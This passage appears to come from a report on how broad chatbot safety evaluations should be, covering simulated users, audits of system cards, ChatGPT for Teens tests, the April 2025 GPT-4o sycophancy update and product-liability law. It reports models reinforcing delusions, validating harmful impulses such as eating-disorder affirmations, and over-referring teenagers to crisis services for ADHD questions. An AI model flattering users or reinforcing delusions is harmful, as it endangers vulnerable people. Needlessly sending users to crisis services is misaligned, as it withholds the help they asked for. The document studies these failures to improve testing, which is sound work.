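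Clinicians' ratings are also hard to interpret. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk, notes that there is no clear standard of realism for simulated conversations. Clinicians may know best how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with chatbots. The paper also warns that a simulated patient may be a stereotype, particularly when the profile combines several identities.

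A simulated user's message can be believable by itself even if real users seldom write like that. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* by comparing groups of conversations. They took 1,000 real conversations, including 62 about mental health and 93 about general health, and had seven kinds of simulated user attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulated users that relied on prompting alone averaged between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also tended to reveal more about themselves and give the chatbot more positive feedback.

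Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are. This is especially worrying for tests of distress, because a simulated boy who explains his whole situation gives the chatbot many chances to recognise the danger, whereas a real one might type "whatever, doesnt matter" and change the subject. A simulator trained on real users' messages came closer to real behaviour overall, but its vocabulary was much less varied. The study used older public collections of conversations and had no separate analysis of teenagers, so we can't tell from it how large the error is for them.

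How often users argue is also uncertain. In tests by Mock and colleagues, chatbots without special instructions failed on mental-health diagnosis about 12 percentage points more often when the simulated teenager pushed back against a limit than when the teenager accepted it. The overall failure rate therefore depends on how many of the simulated teenagers push back. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) studies user pushback using real conversations, but it relies on language models both to simulate users and to label their reactions, so the same errors about human stubbornness could affect both steps.

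Failures in these tests are more informative than passes. If a chatbot encourages a simulated girl to hide her self-harm, a developer would need a good reason to think it would never do the same with a real girl. If the chatbot behaves well, the simulated girl may have been too easy to help. Evaluators can make simulated users harder to help by having them write less, hold information back and refuse suggestions. They should also repeat important tests with a different simulator. If the results change a lot, the 1 in 1,000 bound reflects the choice of simulator more than the chatbot's safety.

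### Testing with real people

The lighter standard includes precautions that AI evaluators could adapt. They are sensible because the tester may show a four-year-old how a lighter works. A parent must give written consent before a child takes part. After the test, the tester asks the children to promise never to try a real lighter, and the parents receive a written notice the same day. If the child operated the surrogate, the notice must say so.

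*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) presents simulated children as a way to avoid the ethical problems of using real children in adversarial tests. This argument is convincing for the most dangerous situations. No researcher should ask a suicidal fourteen-year-old to find out whether a chatbot will encourage him. The same applies to an adult in a psychotic episode, who may also be unable to give meaningful consent.

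It is a much weaker argument against involving teenagers at all. They could read harmless simulated messages and mark the ones that nobody their age would write, which would fill an obvious gap in the work by Mock and colleagues. They could also test crisis notices and privacy settings without discussing anything distressing. Adults who have recovered from a crisis could help write test conversations, with a clinician available if the work upsets them.

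Researchers could learn most from teenagers' real conversations with chatbots, but requiring parental consent would bias the sample. Teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents are unlikely to volunteer if a parent must consent, so the sample would lack many of the people evaluators most need to understand. CPSC accepts tests of child-resistant packaging that other organisations ran without parental consent. AI evaluators should not follow that example, because a teenager's conversations with a chatbot, unlike a child's attempts to open a bottle, may reveal private things that nobody else knows.

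## Judging an existing evaluation suite for missing groups and situations

Most people who need to know whether an evaluation suite is broad enough did not build it. An auditor under Adam's Law, an expert witness for an injured child's family, and a school choosing a homework chatbot all start with somebody else's results. They have to find out which tests are missing and then decide how much each one matters.

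### The matrix

The auditor can draw a table with the eight groups of people as rows and the seven situations as columns, then look for evidence for each of the 56 cells and record the findings using four marks.

| Mark | What the auditor finds | Example for the homework chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | Tests of this kind of person in this situation, scored with that person in mind | Simulated thirteen-year-olds who mention self-harm late in long conversations |
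| Tested by proxy | Tests of a similar person, situation or system | Simulated adults who mention self-harm late in long conversations |
| Not tested, with a reason | A disclosed gap and an explanation | A statement that the chatbot cannot act as an agent, so the developer ran no agent tests |
| Omitted in silence | No test and no explanation | Nothing about children who ask what to do for a sick baby brother |

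Proxies will probably cause the most disputes, because almost every test is a proxy to some degree. The auditor should record whether the proxy is harder or easier than the real case. Four-year-olds are a good proxy for two-year-olds in a test of medicine bottles, but adults are a poor proxy for thirteen-year-olds in a test of cleaning advice, because adults are more likely to notice dangerous advice.

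Evaluations often use single prompts as a proxy for whole conversations. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models, which it has since replaced, responded appropriately to 98.6 to 99.3 per cent of requests involving a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. These are good scores for a first message, but they are weak evidence of how the models would respond to the two-hundredth message in a conversation.

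An auditor should also check the stated reason for leaving a group out. A suite can reasonably leave out young children if an effective age check keeps them off the product, but not just because the terms of service exclude them. Some reasons are true but temporary. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. It published results that October in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In the meantime, people in distress were using a model that failed most of the company's difficult test conversations. An auditor who accepts a temporary reason should ask when the results are due and what protects users until then.

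Different readers can mark the same cell differently because they have access to different evidence. An auditor can ask for unpublished tests, and an expert witness may get them through the court. The school usually has only the system card, though it can ask questions before it signs a contract. If a developer discloses a gap without explaining it, all three should ask why, and treat the cell as silent if the developer doesn't answer.

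### Scoring an answer for a particular person

Including a question that someone in a cell might ask is not enough to test that cell. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) scored the same answers twice, once for a generic user and once for a particular person.

The researchers based their questions on health and finance posts from Reddit and removed anything about the person asking. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be poor, isolated and chronically ill. The final set had 72 profiles, three for each vulnerability level in each of eight themes, such as managing debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, and o3, another OpenAI model, scored the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

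With no information about the person asking, o3 rated the answers about 5, or safe. For highly vulnerable people, it rated the same answers about 3, or somewhat unsafe. Scores dropped this way for all three models, in both health and finance. For people of medium vulnerability, health scores fell to about 4, but finance scores hardly changed. For people of low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 to 6, so the score given without information about the person was, if anything, too low.

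The size of the drop is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against those of human experts. They put more weight on the direction of the effect than on its size. After reading that a client is ill and in debt, o3 might mark down almost any answer. To test this, o3 could score answers that good financial advisers had written for the same clients. If those scores fell too, the drop would be partly due to the scoring.

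The team added one, three or five of the missing details to the question, but this did not fully close the gap, whether the details were ones professionals thought important for safe advice or ones regular chatbot users said they would be likely to mention. An auditor should therefore check what the scorer was told as well as what the simulated user typed. If a suite has a simulated diabetic ask about fasting but the scorer isn't told about the diabetes, the cell is tested only by proxy.

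U-SafeBench, the benchmark in *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), assumes that the model has the user's profile. Even with that profile, the models available in early 2025 failed to adjust their answers safely. Prompting them to reason step by step helped, but most remained inadequate for real use. A passing result is evidence of how a model treats users whose profiles it has, but only a proxy for how it treats a stranger who opens a new account and types one line.

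### Children and delusions

Benchmarks for particular groups can fill some rows of the matrix, though each leaves out part of its row. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), which grew out of a middle-school chatbot that students sometimes misused, measures whether a model refuses unsafe or inappropriate requests from children. Six models tested with different system prompts varied substantially in their compliance. An auditor therefore needs to know which system prompt the developer used, because a test under one prompt is only a proxy for how the model behaves under another.

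*CAREBench* (2026) compares the coverage of earlier child-safety benchmarks. MinorBench tests children as users, but omits adults who use AI against children and risks that come from a child's relationship with the chatbot. Neither experts nor parents validated it. SproutBench includes emotional dependency, but no clinicians or child-safety specialists annotated it. *CAREBench* covers both children who use AI and adults who use it against them, and concentrates on early warning signs that often come before openly harmful content. Readers of a system card can easily miss whether a test covers child users or adults who use AI against children, because developers call both kinds of test "child safety".

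Psychosis-bench is the best-known 2025 benchmark covering people prone to delusion. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) reports that every model tested tended to reinforce delusions, help with harmful plans and offer too little safety advice. The conversations had twelve steps, so they could show a model gradually accepting a false belief, but they were far shorter than Jacob Irwin's exchanges with ChatGPT. The benchmark also had few scenarios, so it is hard to say which kinds of delusion are worst.

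*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) has more precise criteria for a good reply. A scoring model checks separately whether the chatbot labelled the user's beliefs delusional and whether it endorsed them. Either counts against the chatbot, but acknowledging that the user sounds frightened does not. A suite that only counted refusals would miss both faults. However, the scoring model is given only one message and one reply, so this too is a proxy for prolonged use.

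Newer models reinforce delusions and mania much less often than those of 2025. On 31 August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that studies AI systems' behaviour, published an evaluation of 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between the models and 157 simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and scored 14 kinds of behaviour that it had defined with over 30 clinical experts. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 per cent of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2 to 36 per cent.

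Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But the range matters to a buyer, because two companies could both truthfully advertise a recent model even if one company's model reinforced delusions many times as often as the other's. Transluce also found that recent models would still help with creative writing when details suggested the story was about the user's own suicide. An auditor who marked only the "distress" column for suicidal users and left "role-play" blank would have missed this problem.

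### Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, promising stronger protections and more parental controls in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. It said it would apply them automatically to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. Common Sense Media had just finished a round of tests on teenagers' accounts, so it could repeat the prompts and compare the results.

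The resulting assessment, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch. Child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. Testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered accounts registered to thirteen-year-olds.

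| Share of the 201 replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk". It acknowledged that ChatGPT generally refused to engage in sexual role-play or to give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and its clinicians thought much of the content was sound. Its main complaint was that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the cases in which a teenager needed outside help.

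The comparison over time is weaker evidence than the figures from after the launch. The fall from 77 to 74 per cent is about six replies, which chance could easily explain. The fall in hotlines is about twenty replies, concentrated in a few subjects. For prompts about depression, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 63 per cent to 3 per cent. The institute points out that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen mode is not the only possible cause. These doubts about the comparison don't excuse the 26 per cent of cases that ChatGPT missed after the launch.

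Other tests covered parts of the product that no model benchmark would reach. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents' accounts and wrote as four teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. Their messages were explicit from early in the conversation, but no parent received an alert. Two accounts with weeks of test conversations produced four alerts. Two of these arrived before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on those subjects.

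Testers also registered accounts as nineteen-year-olds but behaved like children, talking about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. After about 1,000 prompts over seven days, ChatGPT had acknowledged that the user was 13, but OpenAI's system had not moved any of the accounts to the teen version.

One exchange belongs in the cell that combines memory with delusion. A tester told ChatGPT that they had not slept for three days, were hearing voices and were receiving secret messages, then wrote that it had all been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it also recommended talking to an adult. A suite that tested memory only with ordinary users, and psychosis only with memory turned off, would miss this problem.

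OpenAI disputes the findings. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's explanation that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours, and that much of the testing of alerts happened before linking was complete. OpenAI told the institute that the delay was about three hours. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than that and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion, but without the number in each group, readers can't tell how much of the evidence came from accounts that had been linked long enough. The institute could easily settle the matter by linking new accounts a day early and repeating the test. Parents faced the same delay, and OpenAI's help page didn't mention the three-hour requirement until after the tests.

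The company also says that its age prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some additional protection in the meantime. The seven-day test shows that a thirteen-year-old who lies about her age may use the adult version for at least a week, but it is too short to show that the system never works.

OpenAI says its own, larger dataset shows that it displayed hotlines to users under 18 more often during the period. Both OpenAI and the institute could be right, because a count of displays can rise when more teenagers are in crisis or when ChatGPT offers hotlines to people who don't need them. The institute found signs of overuse: ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that its clinicians thought did not need one. To rebut the institute's finding on crisis referrals, OpenAI would have to publish the share of cases warranting a referral in which the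 teenager got help.

According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose services it evaluates. This funding is less of a worry here because the assessment was not favourable.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests also have gaps. They left out voice mode, image generation and group chats, and all came from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area. The institute discloses these limits but doesn't explain them. It also tested nobody under 13. It found no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to thirteen-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds, which is a reason to split the "teenagers" row in a fuller audit.

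### A first audit of two system cards

A review can start with the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) and the detailed contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The table compares the tests named in the summary's account of safeguards with the headings on safety, robustness and health in OpenAI's list. A blank means only that the summary or contents list doesn't mention a test, and the full card may still cover it.

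| People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 13 | "Child safety", with no ages | Tests for users under 18, with no ages |
| Teenagers | "Child safety", with no ages | Tests for users under 18 |
| People in a mental-health crisis | Mental-health tests | Mental-health tests with simulated users |
| People prone to delusion | Possibly the mental-health tests | Possibly the mental-health tests |
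| Older people | None named | None named |
| People with disabilities | None named | None named |
| Speakers of less-served languages | None named | None named |
| People asking for or about others | Tests on tracking and surveillance | None named |

The row for people in crisis is the clearest for both companies. The rows for children are harder to mark for Opus 5.5, because "child safety" could refer to a child who uses Claude or an adult who uses it to harm a child. Neither row should count as tested until the auditor knows which meaning applies.

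Anthropic also tested for bias, which may involve older or disabled people. But testing whether a model stereotypes an eighty-year-old does not check whether it gives her safe advice about her medication. The tests on tracking and surveillance are a reasonable proxy for testing risks to some bystanders, such as the woman whose former boyfriend wants her address. Opus 5.5 did worse in this area than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, in multi-turn conversations.

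Coverage of situations is just as uneven. The summary mentions multi-turn tests, jailbreaks and autonomous agents, and its mental-health tests presumably include distress, but it mentions no test of memory, reliance on advice or role-play. The three groups with no named test leave 21 of the 56 cells blank, and these three situations leave another 15 blank among the remaining groups, for a total of 36 after a first pass. Not all of the other 20 are tested either. For example, Anthropic tested agents, but the summary describes no test of an agent working for a confused older man who never looks at what it is doing.

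The auditor should then look for the scores behind any verbal comparisons. Anthropic describes the child-safety and mental-health results as comparable to those of Opus 5, and an earlier Anthropic summary describes Opus 5's results as comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8. A buyer has to follow these comparisons back until one gives a score. Six releases could each do half a percentage point worse than the last and still be called "comparable", even though the failure rate had risen from 1 per cent to 4 per cent.

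For an auditor of GPT-6 Astra's suite, the biggest question is whether any of the simulated users in the mental-health tests are under 18. OpenAI lists those tests under one heading and its tests for users under 18 under another, so both cells look full. If none of the simulated users in distress is under 18, the suite tests teenagers and distress separately and has only a proxy for a teenager in distress, which is the case in *Raine*. The institute's results for ChatGPT for Teens suggest that this combination deserves its own test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, adds a benchmark called MentalHealthBench, and the auditor should ask the same question about it.

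Outside tests may cover some of what a developer's suite misses, but some study other questions. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks to test whether the model would speed up AI research at Anthropic. A buyer who sees "external testing" in the card should not assume that anyone outside the company tested the model with children. Transluce's evaluation is closer to what the buyer needs, but it covers models released up to July, so it is another proxy for both of these September models.

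### Why a gap may matter less than it looks

Developers may know much more than they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, to make its simulated users more realistic. Companies also have a good reason to keep some test questions secret, since a model can learn the answers to a public benchmark. An expert witness who treated every gap in a system card as a missing test could be proved wrong in court when the developer produced the results. It is safer to write "no published test" until the developer has said whether it ran one.

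Protection can also come from the product instead of the model. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave some worse replies about suicide and self-harm and had some weaknesses in child safety, but said that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with these problems. Someone who read only the models' scores would overestimate the app's danger. But a company that builds a homework chatbot on one of these models writes its own system prompt, so its users would lack this protection unless the company added something similar.

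An auditor shouldn't assume that an app is safer than the model behind it. Transluce compared the two using special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the companies' own chatbots than through their APIs. This is an overall result across several models, so it is consistent with Anthropic's account of a particular fix. When an auditor asks about a gap and the developer points to a safeguard in the product, the auditor should ask for a test with the safeguard on and off.

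Filling a cell badly may be worse than leaving it blank. The simplest way to cover older people is to tell a model to play a forgetful widow who cannot use her phone. That would fill the row, but most older users are nothing like her. The client profiles in *Safe for Whom?* have a milder version of this problem, because professionals imagined the clients and no real client checked the profiles. Training a chatbot to pass a crude test may also make it worse for the people the test was supposed to represent. For example, the chatbot might send every teenager who mentions ADHD to a crisis service. The institute warns that a teenager who keeps getting referrals she does not need may have stopped reading them by the time she needs one.

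Some cells should also stay empty because testing them would take more resources than it is worth. The developer should be able to explain each omission by showing that calculation.

For the remaining blanks, running a small test is often quicker than arguing about them, and an expert witness will probably have to run the missing test anyway. A school whose pupils speak Yoruba at home could run about sixty conversations with simulated pupils before it signs the contract, and have a Yoruba-speaking teacher check that they write like real ones.

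## Recording, disclosing and updating the scope after release

A school that tests a chatbot before signing a contract learns how the chatbot behaves that week. Over the next year, the developer may replace the model, pupils will find new uses for the chatbot, and researchers may document a danger that nobody had tested for. Complaints, incident reports, usage logs and published studies add to what the developer can foresee, and so to its constructive knowledge. A good reason for leaving a group out of the evaluation at release may therefore no longer hold six months later.

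### The duty to warn after a sale

In July 2006, Roderick Jenks fell from the back of a golf car at a New Hampshire racetrack and was seriously injured. Textron, the manufacturer, had put a warning on the dashboard about riding on the back, but a warning there was no use to somebody on the back. Three years earlier, a person had died in a similar fall, and a lawyer for the family had written to ask Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. An assistant general counsel at Textron asked for more details but apparently did not pass the information on within the company.

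The question in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012) was whether Textron had a duty to warn people after it sold the car. Section 10 of the Restatement on products liability makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to do so, if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. Four conditions must hold:

- the seller is aware that its product could well cause serious harm, or ought to be
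- it can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk
- it can communicate a warning effectively, and those people can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

New Hampshire's highest court had never ruled on this duty, but courts in several other states had accepted a similar one. The federal judge predicted that the New Hampshire court would accept section 10 and allowed the claim to go to trial. Under a comment to section 10, the duty applies whether or not the product was defective when sold. A developer therefore could not defeat such a claim just by showing that its tests were adequate at release.

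The evidence that Textron knew of the danger included the family's letter and national data on golf car accidents. The judge also cited a New Hampshire case about a snowplough mount, in which the state's highest court agreed that other people's lawsuits were relevant to what the manufacturer knew. By that reasoning, each new complaint about a chatbot and a distressed teenager makes it harder for the developer to justify leaving such teenagers out of its next tests.

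Warning users is usually much easier for a chatbot developer than it was for Textron, which would have had to trace a car through a dealer to a racetrack. The developer can display a notice in the app the same day. But a developer that has published its model's weights, the files that let anyone run the model on their own computers, may not know who has a copy. The bigger problem is that a warning may do nothing for a user who believes the chatbot has revealed a secret truth to him. Changing the model would protect him better, but section 10 deals only with warnings.

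### Reporting a danger to a regulator

American makers of consumer products also have to tell the government about dangers they discover. Section 15(b) of the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) applies when a company obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury to the public, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The company must then immediately inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is truly unsure whether it has to report can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. A company may have to report even if its product has not hurt anyone.

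Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), companies should study complaints, lawsuits, results from independent laboratories and relevant experience abroad. CPSC treats a company as having information once it reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance. A letter to an assistant general counsel would probably meet that test. CPSC also considers foreseeable misuse and the groups exposed, such as children and older people, when it judges how severe a risk is. The facts in a report can therefore help a company see whom its tests have missed.

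This duty probably does not cover a chatbot that a child uses in a browser. The statute defines a consumer product as an "article", which fits a talking teddy bear much better than a website. CPSC's work on AI has also focused on physical products. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products*, its staff proposed a way to evaluate AI inside such products. Crowell & Moring's *Playtime With AI?* (2026) reports that three senators wrote to the agency about AI in children's toys in early 2026.

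A chatbot developer could still copy the procedure by naming a person to receive reports of harm, giving that person ten working days to decide whether the tests need to change, and requiring a written reason whenever they decide against a change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user even when that is bad for the user. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The company acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to a Bloomberg report described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

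OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started returning users to an earlier version of GPT‑4o the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of ChatGPT users as 500 million a week. If 0.07 per cent of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a typical week, as OpenAI estimated for its users that October, that was about 350,000 people.

The company had tested the update in four main ways.

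| Type of test | What OpenAI looked at | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | They were not broad or deep enough |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to staff who talked to it | Some testers felt that something was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health | None that could block the release measured sycophancy |
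| A/B test | Whether a small number of real users liked the new version | They seemed to like it |

User approval was an especially poor measure here because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI trusted it over its own testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call."

OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. It had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but it had not made their work part of the release process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification for its models had a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI had a better excuse for missing the cause, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI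 thought the combination may have made the model more sycophantic.

OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Its list of situations was out of date. If OpenAI had regularly compared the list with what people were asking, it might have noticed this before the update exposed it.

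After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when users liked the new version, and to publishing the known limitations of smaller updates. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early.

Since OpenAI published this account on 2 May 2025, developers have had much less excuse for releasing a chatbot without testing it for sycophancy. Competitors could read the account as easily as the asbestos manufacturers in *Borel* could read the medical journals. OpenAI would find it even harder to plead ignorance, because a lawyer can compare its later releases with its own promises. Jacob Irwin exchanged his 1,460 messages with ChatGPT that month, after the rollback. If his allegations are true, the restored version could also encourage a delusion, so withdrawing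 the update had not removed the danger.

### When testing increases a developer's legal bill

If a developer finds a danger in testing and releases the product after fixing only part of it, an injured person's lawyer can use the test results to show the jury that the developer knew about the rest. A competitor that never tested for the danger has no such results to hand over.

The earlier example of a chatbot that fails suicidal users late in long conversations shows how this could discourage testing. Suppose the fault would cause $31.2 million of harm, a $200,000 test would find it and a $2 million fix would prevent 65 per cent of the harm. Testing and fixing would then prevent $20.3 million of harm for $2.2 million. But suppose also, using invented percentages, that injured people recover 10 per cent of their losses from a developer that never tested and 30 per cent from one whose own test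 found the danger. The first figure is lower because many people do not sue and others cannot prove what the developer should have known.

The developer that does nothing pays $3.1 million. The developer that tests pays $5.5 million, made up of $2.2 million for the test and fix and $3.3 million for its 30 per cent share of the remaining $10.9 million of harm. Even if the test and fix were free, it would pay slightly more than the developer that does nothing.

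This problem depends on juries punishing knowledge more than they reward care. If jurors took the test and partial fix as evidence that the developer acted reasonably, injured people might recover less from that developer than from the one that never looked, and the problem would disappear. But in *Benavides*, Tesla's own records of McGee's inattention helped the plaintiffs, and the jury awarded punitive damages on top of compensation.

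### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Sunayana Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), argues that the law currently expects foresight from people who do not have it. People predict one another fairly well because they share biology and experience, but AI systems fail in ways that no person would. In Rane's examples, an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves had learned to recognise snow, and Anthropic's model Claude, put in charge of an office vending machine, stocked it with tungsten cubes. People also tend to trust anything that writes fluently, so Rane thinks ordinary users should not have to foresee what an AI system will do.

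Developers could find out much more by testing, but Rane argues that they have little incentive to test thoroughly or to share what they learn. She would change this with legal presumptions, which are assumptions that a court makes until somebody disproves them. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions with a significant possibility of harm. A developer could rebut these presumptions in several ways:

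- publishing analyses of how its model behaves, including how it fails
- having independent testers examine a representative sample of the ways people actually use it
- letting trustworthy outsiders check the data and code behind the tests
- putting the model through a review before anyone uses it for a new purpose.

Developers that did this would have more protection in court, and the rest would be "fully exposed."

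Rane's account of unpredictability matters less for choosing a scope than for explaining an individual failure. Evaluators can foresee that children will ask a chatbot about cleaning products without predicting its exact words. Her argument is stronger for traits that nobody would think to list. She imagines a self-driving car that fails to recognise red-haired jaywalkers. No evaluator would make red-haired people a separate group, but a test with a wide variety of pedestrians might reveal the fault. Evaluators therefore have good reason to vary simulated users in ways unrelated to the listed groups.

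OpenAI and Anthropic publish some tests of how their systems could go wrong, although Rane claims that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini "do not publicly reveal any testing or behavioral analyses" of this. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card included results on mental health and emotional reliance, and the September 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra cover jailbreaks, mental health and child safety. Anthropic also published the study that Rane uses as her source for the vending machine story.

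The evidence supports a narrower claim much better: developers publish a good deal of testing, but outsiders often cannot tell which groups of people the tests were meant to cover. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card and the contents list of the GPT-6 Astra card name no test for three of the eight groups listed earlier. In May 2025, OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards only for big launches, although an update like the one to GPT-4o could reach just as many people.

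Rane presents no evidence that developers have skipped tests for fear of creating evidence. Interviewees in the study by Reuel and colleagues gave other reasons for choosing tests, such as product adoption and regulation. But a developer would be unlikely to admit to avoiding a test on legal grounds, so the lack of evidence does not rule this out.

Her standard for rebutting the presumptions needs some changes. A representative sample contains very few of the people at greatest risk. If 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a random sample of 3,000 users would include four or five of them. Testers need to include many more people from high-risk groups. The protection should also cover only the people and situations tested. A developer that paid for an independent evaluation with adults should still face the presumption when a thirteen-year-old gets hurt,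 because otherwise the cheapest way to satisfy the rule would be to commission a narrow test.

### Four ways to change the incentive

Constructive knowledge already gives developers less reason to stay ignorant, because courts ask what they should have found. Consumer product law uses a similar standard for penalties. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), "knowing" includes what a reasonable person would have learned by taking due care to check. In the example, the developer would be better off testing if this principle doubled the share of losses recovered by people injured by an untested product, from 10 to 20 per cent.

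| Rule | Cost to a developer that does not test | Cost to a developer that tests and fixes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $3.1 million | $5.5 million |
| Constructive knowledge raises recovery from the untested product to 20% | $6.2 million | $5.5 million |
| A safe harbour lowers recovery from the tested product to 5% | $3.1 million | $2.7 million |

A safe harbour, which protects a company that follows certain steps, also makes testing the cheaper choice. Harm falls by the same amount under both rules, but people who are still injured recover about $0.5 million in total under the safe harbour, compared with about $3.3 million under the other rule. Much of the developer's incentive under the safe harbour therefore comes from reducing injured people's compensation.

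A safe harbour from government penalties avoids this problem. Arnold & Porter (2008) describe one that the CPSC offered companies that volunteered to use objective criteria for reporting dangers. It protected them from civil penalties for reporting late, but not from claims by injured customers. Rane suggests safe harbours only for extraordinary or low-risk cases, and that caution seems right for chatbots that talk to children.

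Courts can also draw an adverse inference when a company fails to produce records. Rane notes that the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had to hire a forensic expert to recover crash data that Tesla had long said it did not have. An inference that applies only to lost or destroyed records might encourage developers to create fewer of them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill addresses this by requiring developers to keep records of their testing. A developer that ran no tests would then have trouble producing them, and its ignorance would count against it.

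Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person generally cannot prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by pointing to a measure the company took after the injury, if taking it earlier would have made the injury less likely. A court can still admit evidence of the measure for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes this. Without the rule, a company might hesitate to fix a product while somebody was suing over it.

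The rule gives developers limited protection. Under it, somebody injured in early April 2025 generally could not use OpenAI's later sycophancy tests to prove that the company had been at fault, but somebody injured that August could, because the company had introduced the tests before the injury. The rule also covers only measures, and a study of what went wrong may not count as one, so a court might admit the study even if it excluded the fix that followed.

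Judges do not always apply Rule 407 where one might expect it. Textron began putting warnings on the back of its golf cars in 2008, two years after Jenks fell. The judge counted this as evidence that a reasonable seller could have thought a warning necessary. He did not discuss Rule 407, although he was deciding only whether the claim could go to trial. State courts have their own versions of the rule, which differ on whether they cover strict liability. That difference matters for the suits against OpenAI in California's state courts.

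Constructive knowledge and compulsory records look like the best combination for evaluation scope. Rule 407 encourages repairs but does little to encourage a developer to look for dangers before anyone is hurt.

### What to put in a scope record

A scope record is a dated list of the people and situations a developer considered, with the reasons for testing or excluding each one. Makers of children's products already keep comparable records. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recordkeeping* section requires them to keep the product's certificate, the results of each outside certification test and records of periodic testing.

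For the homework chatbot, one entry might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| People and situation | Children aged 11 to 13 who act on advice about household chores |
| Evidence | Pupils asked about cleaning during a trial at two schools |
| Decision and reason | Include, because a wrong answer could injure a child within minutes |
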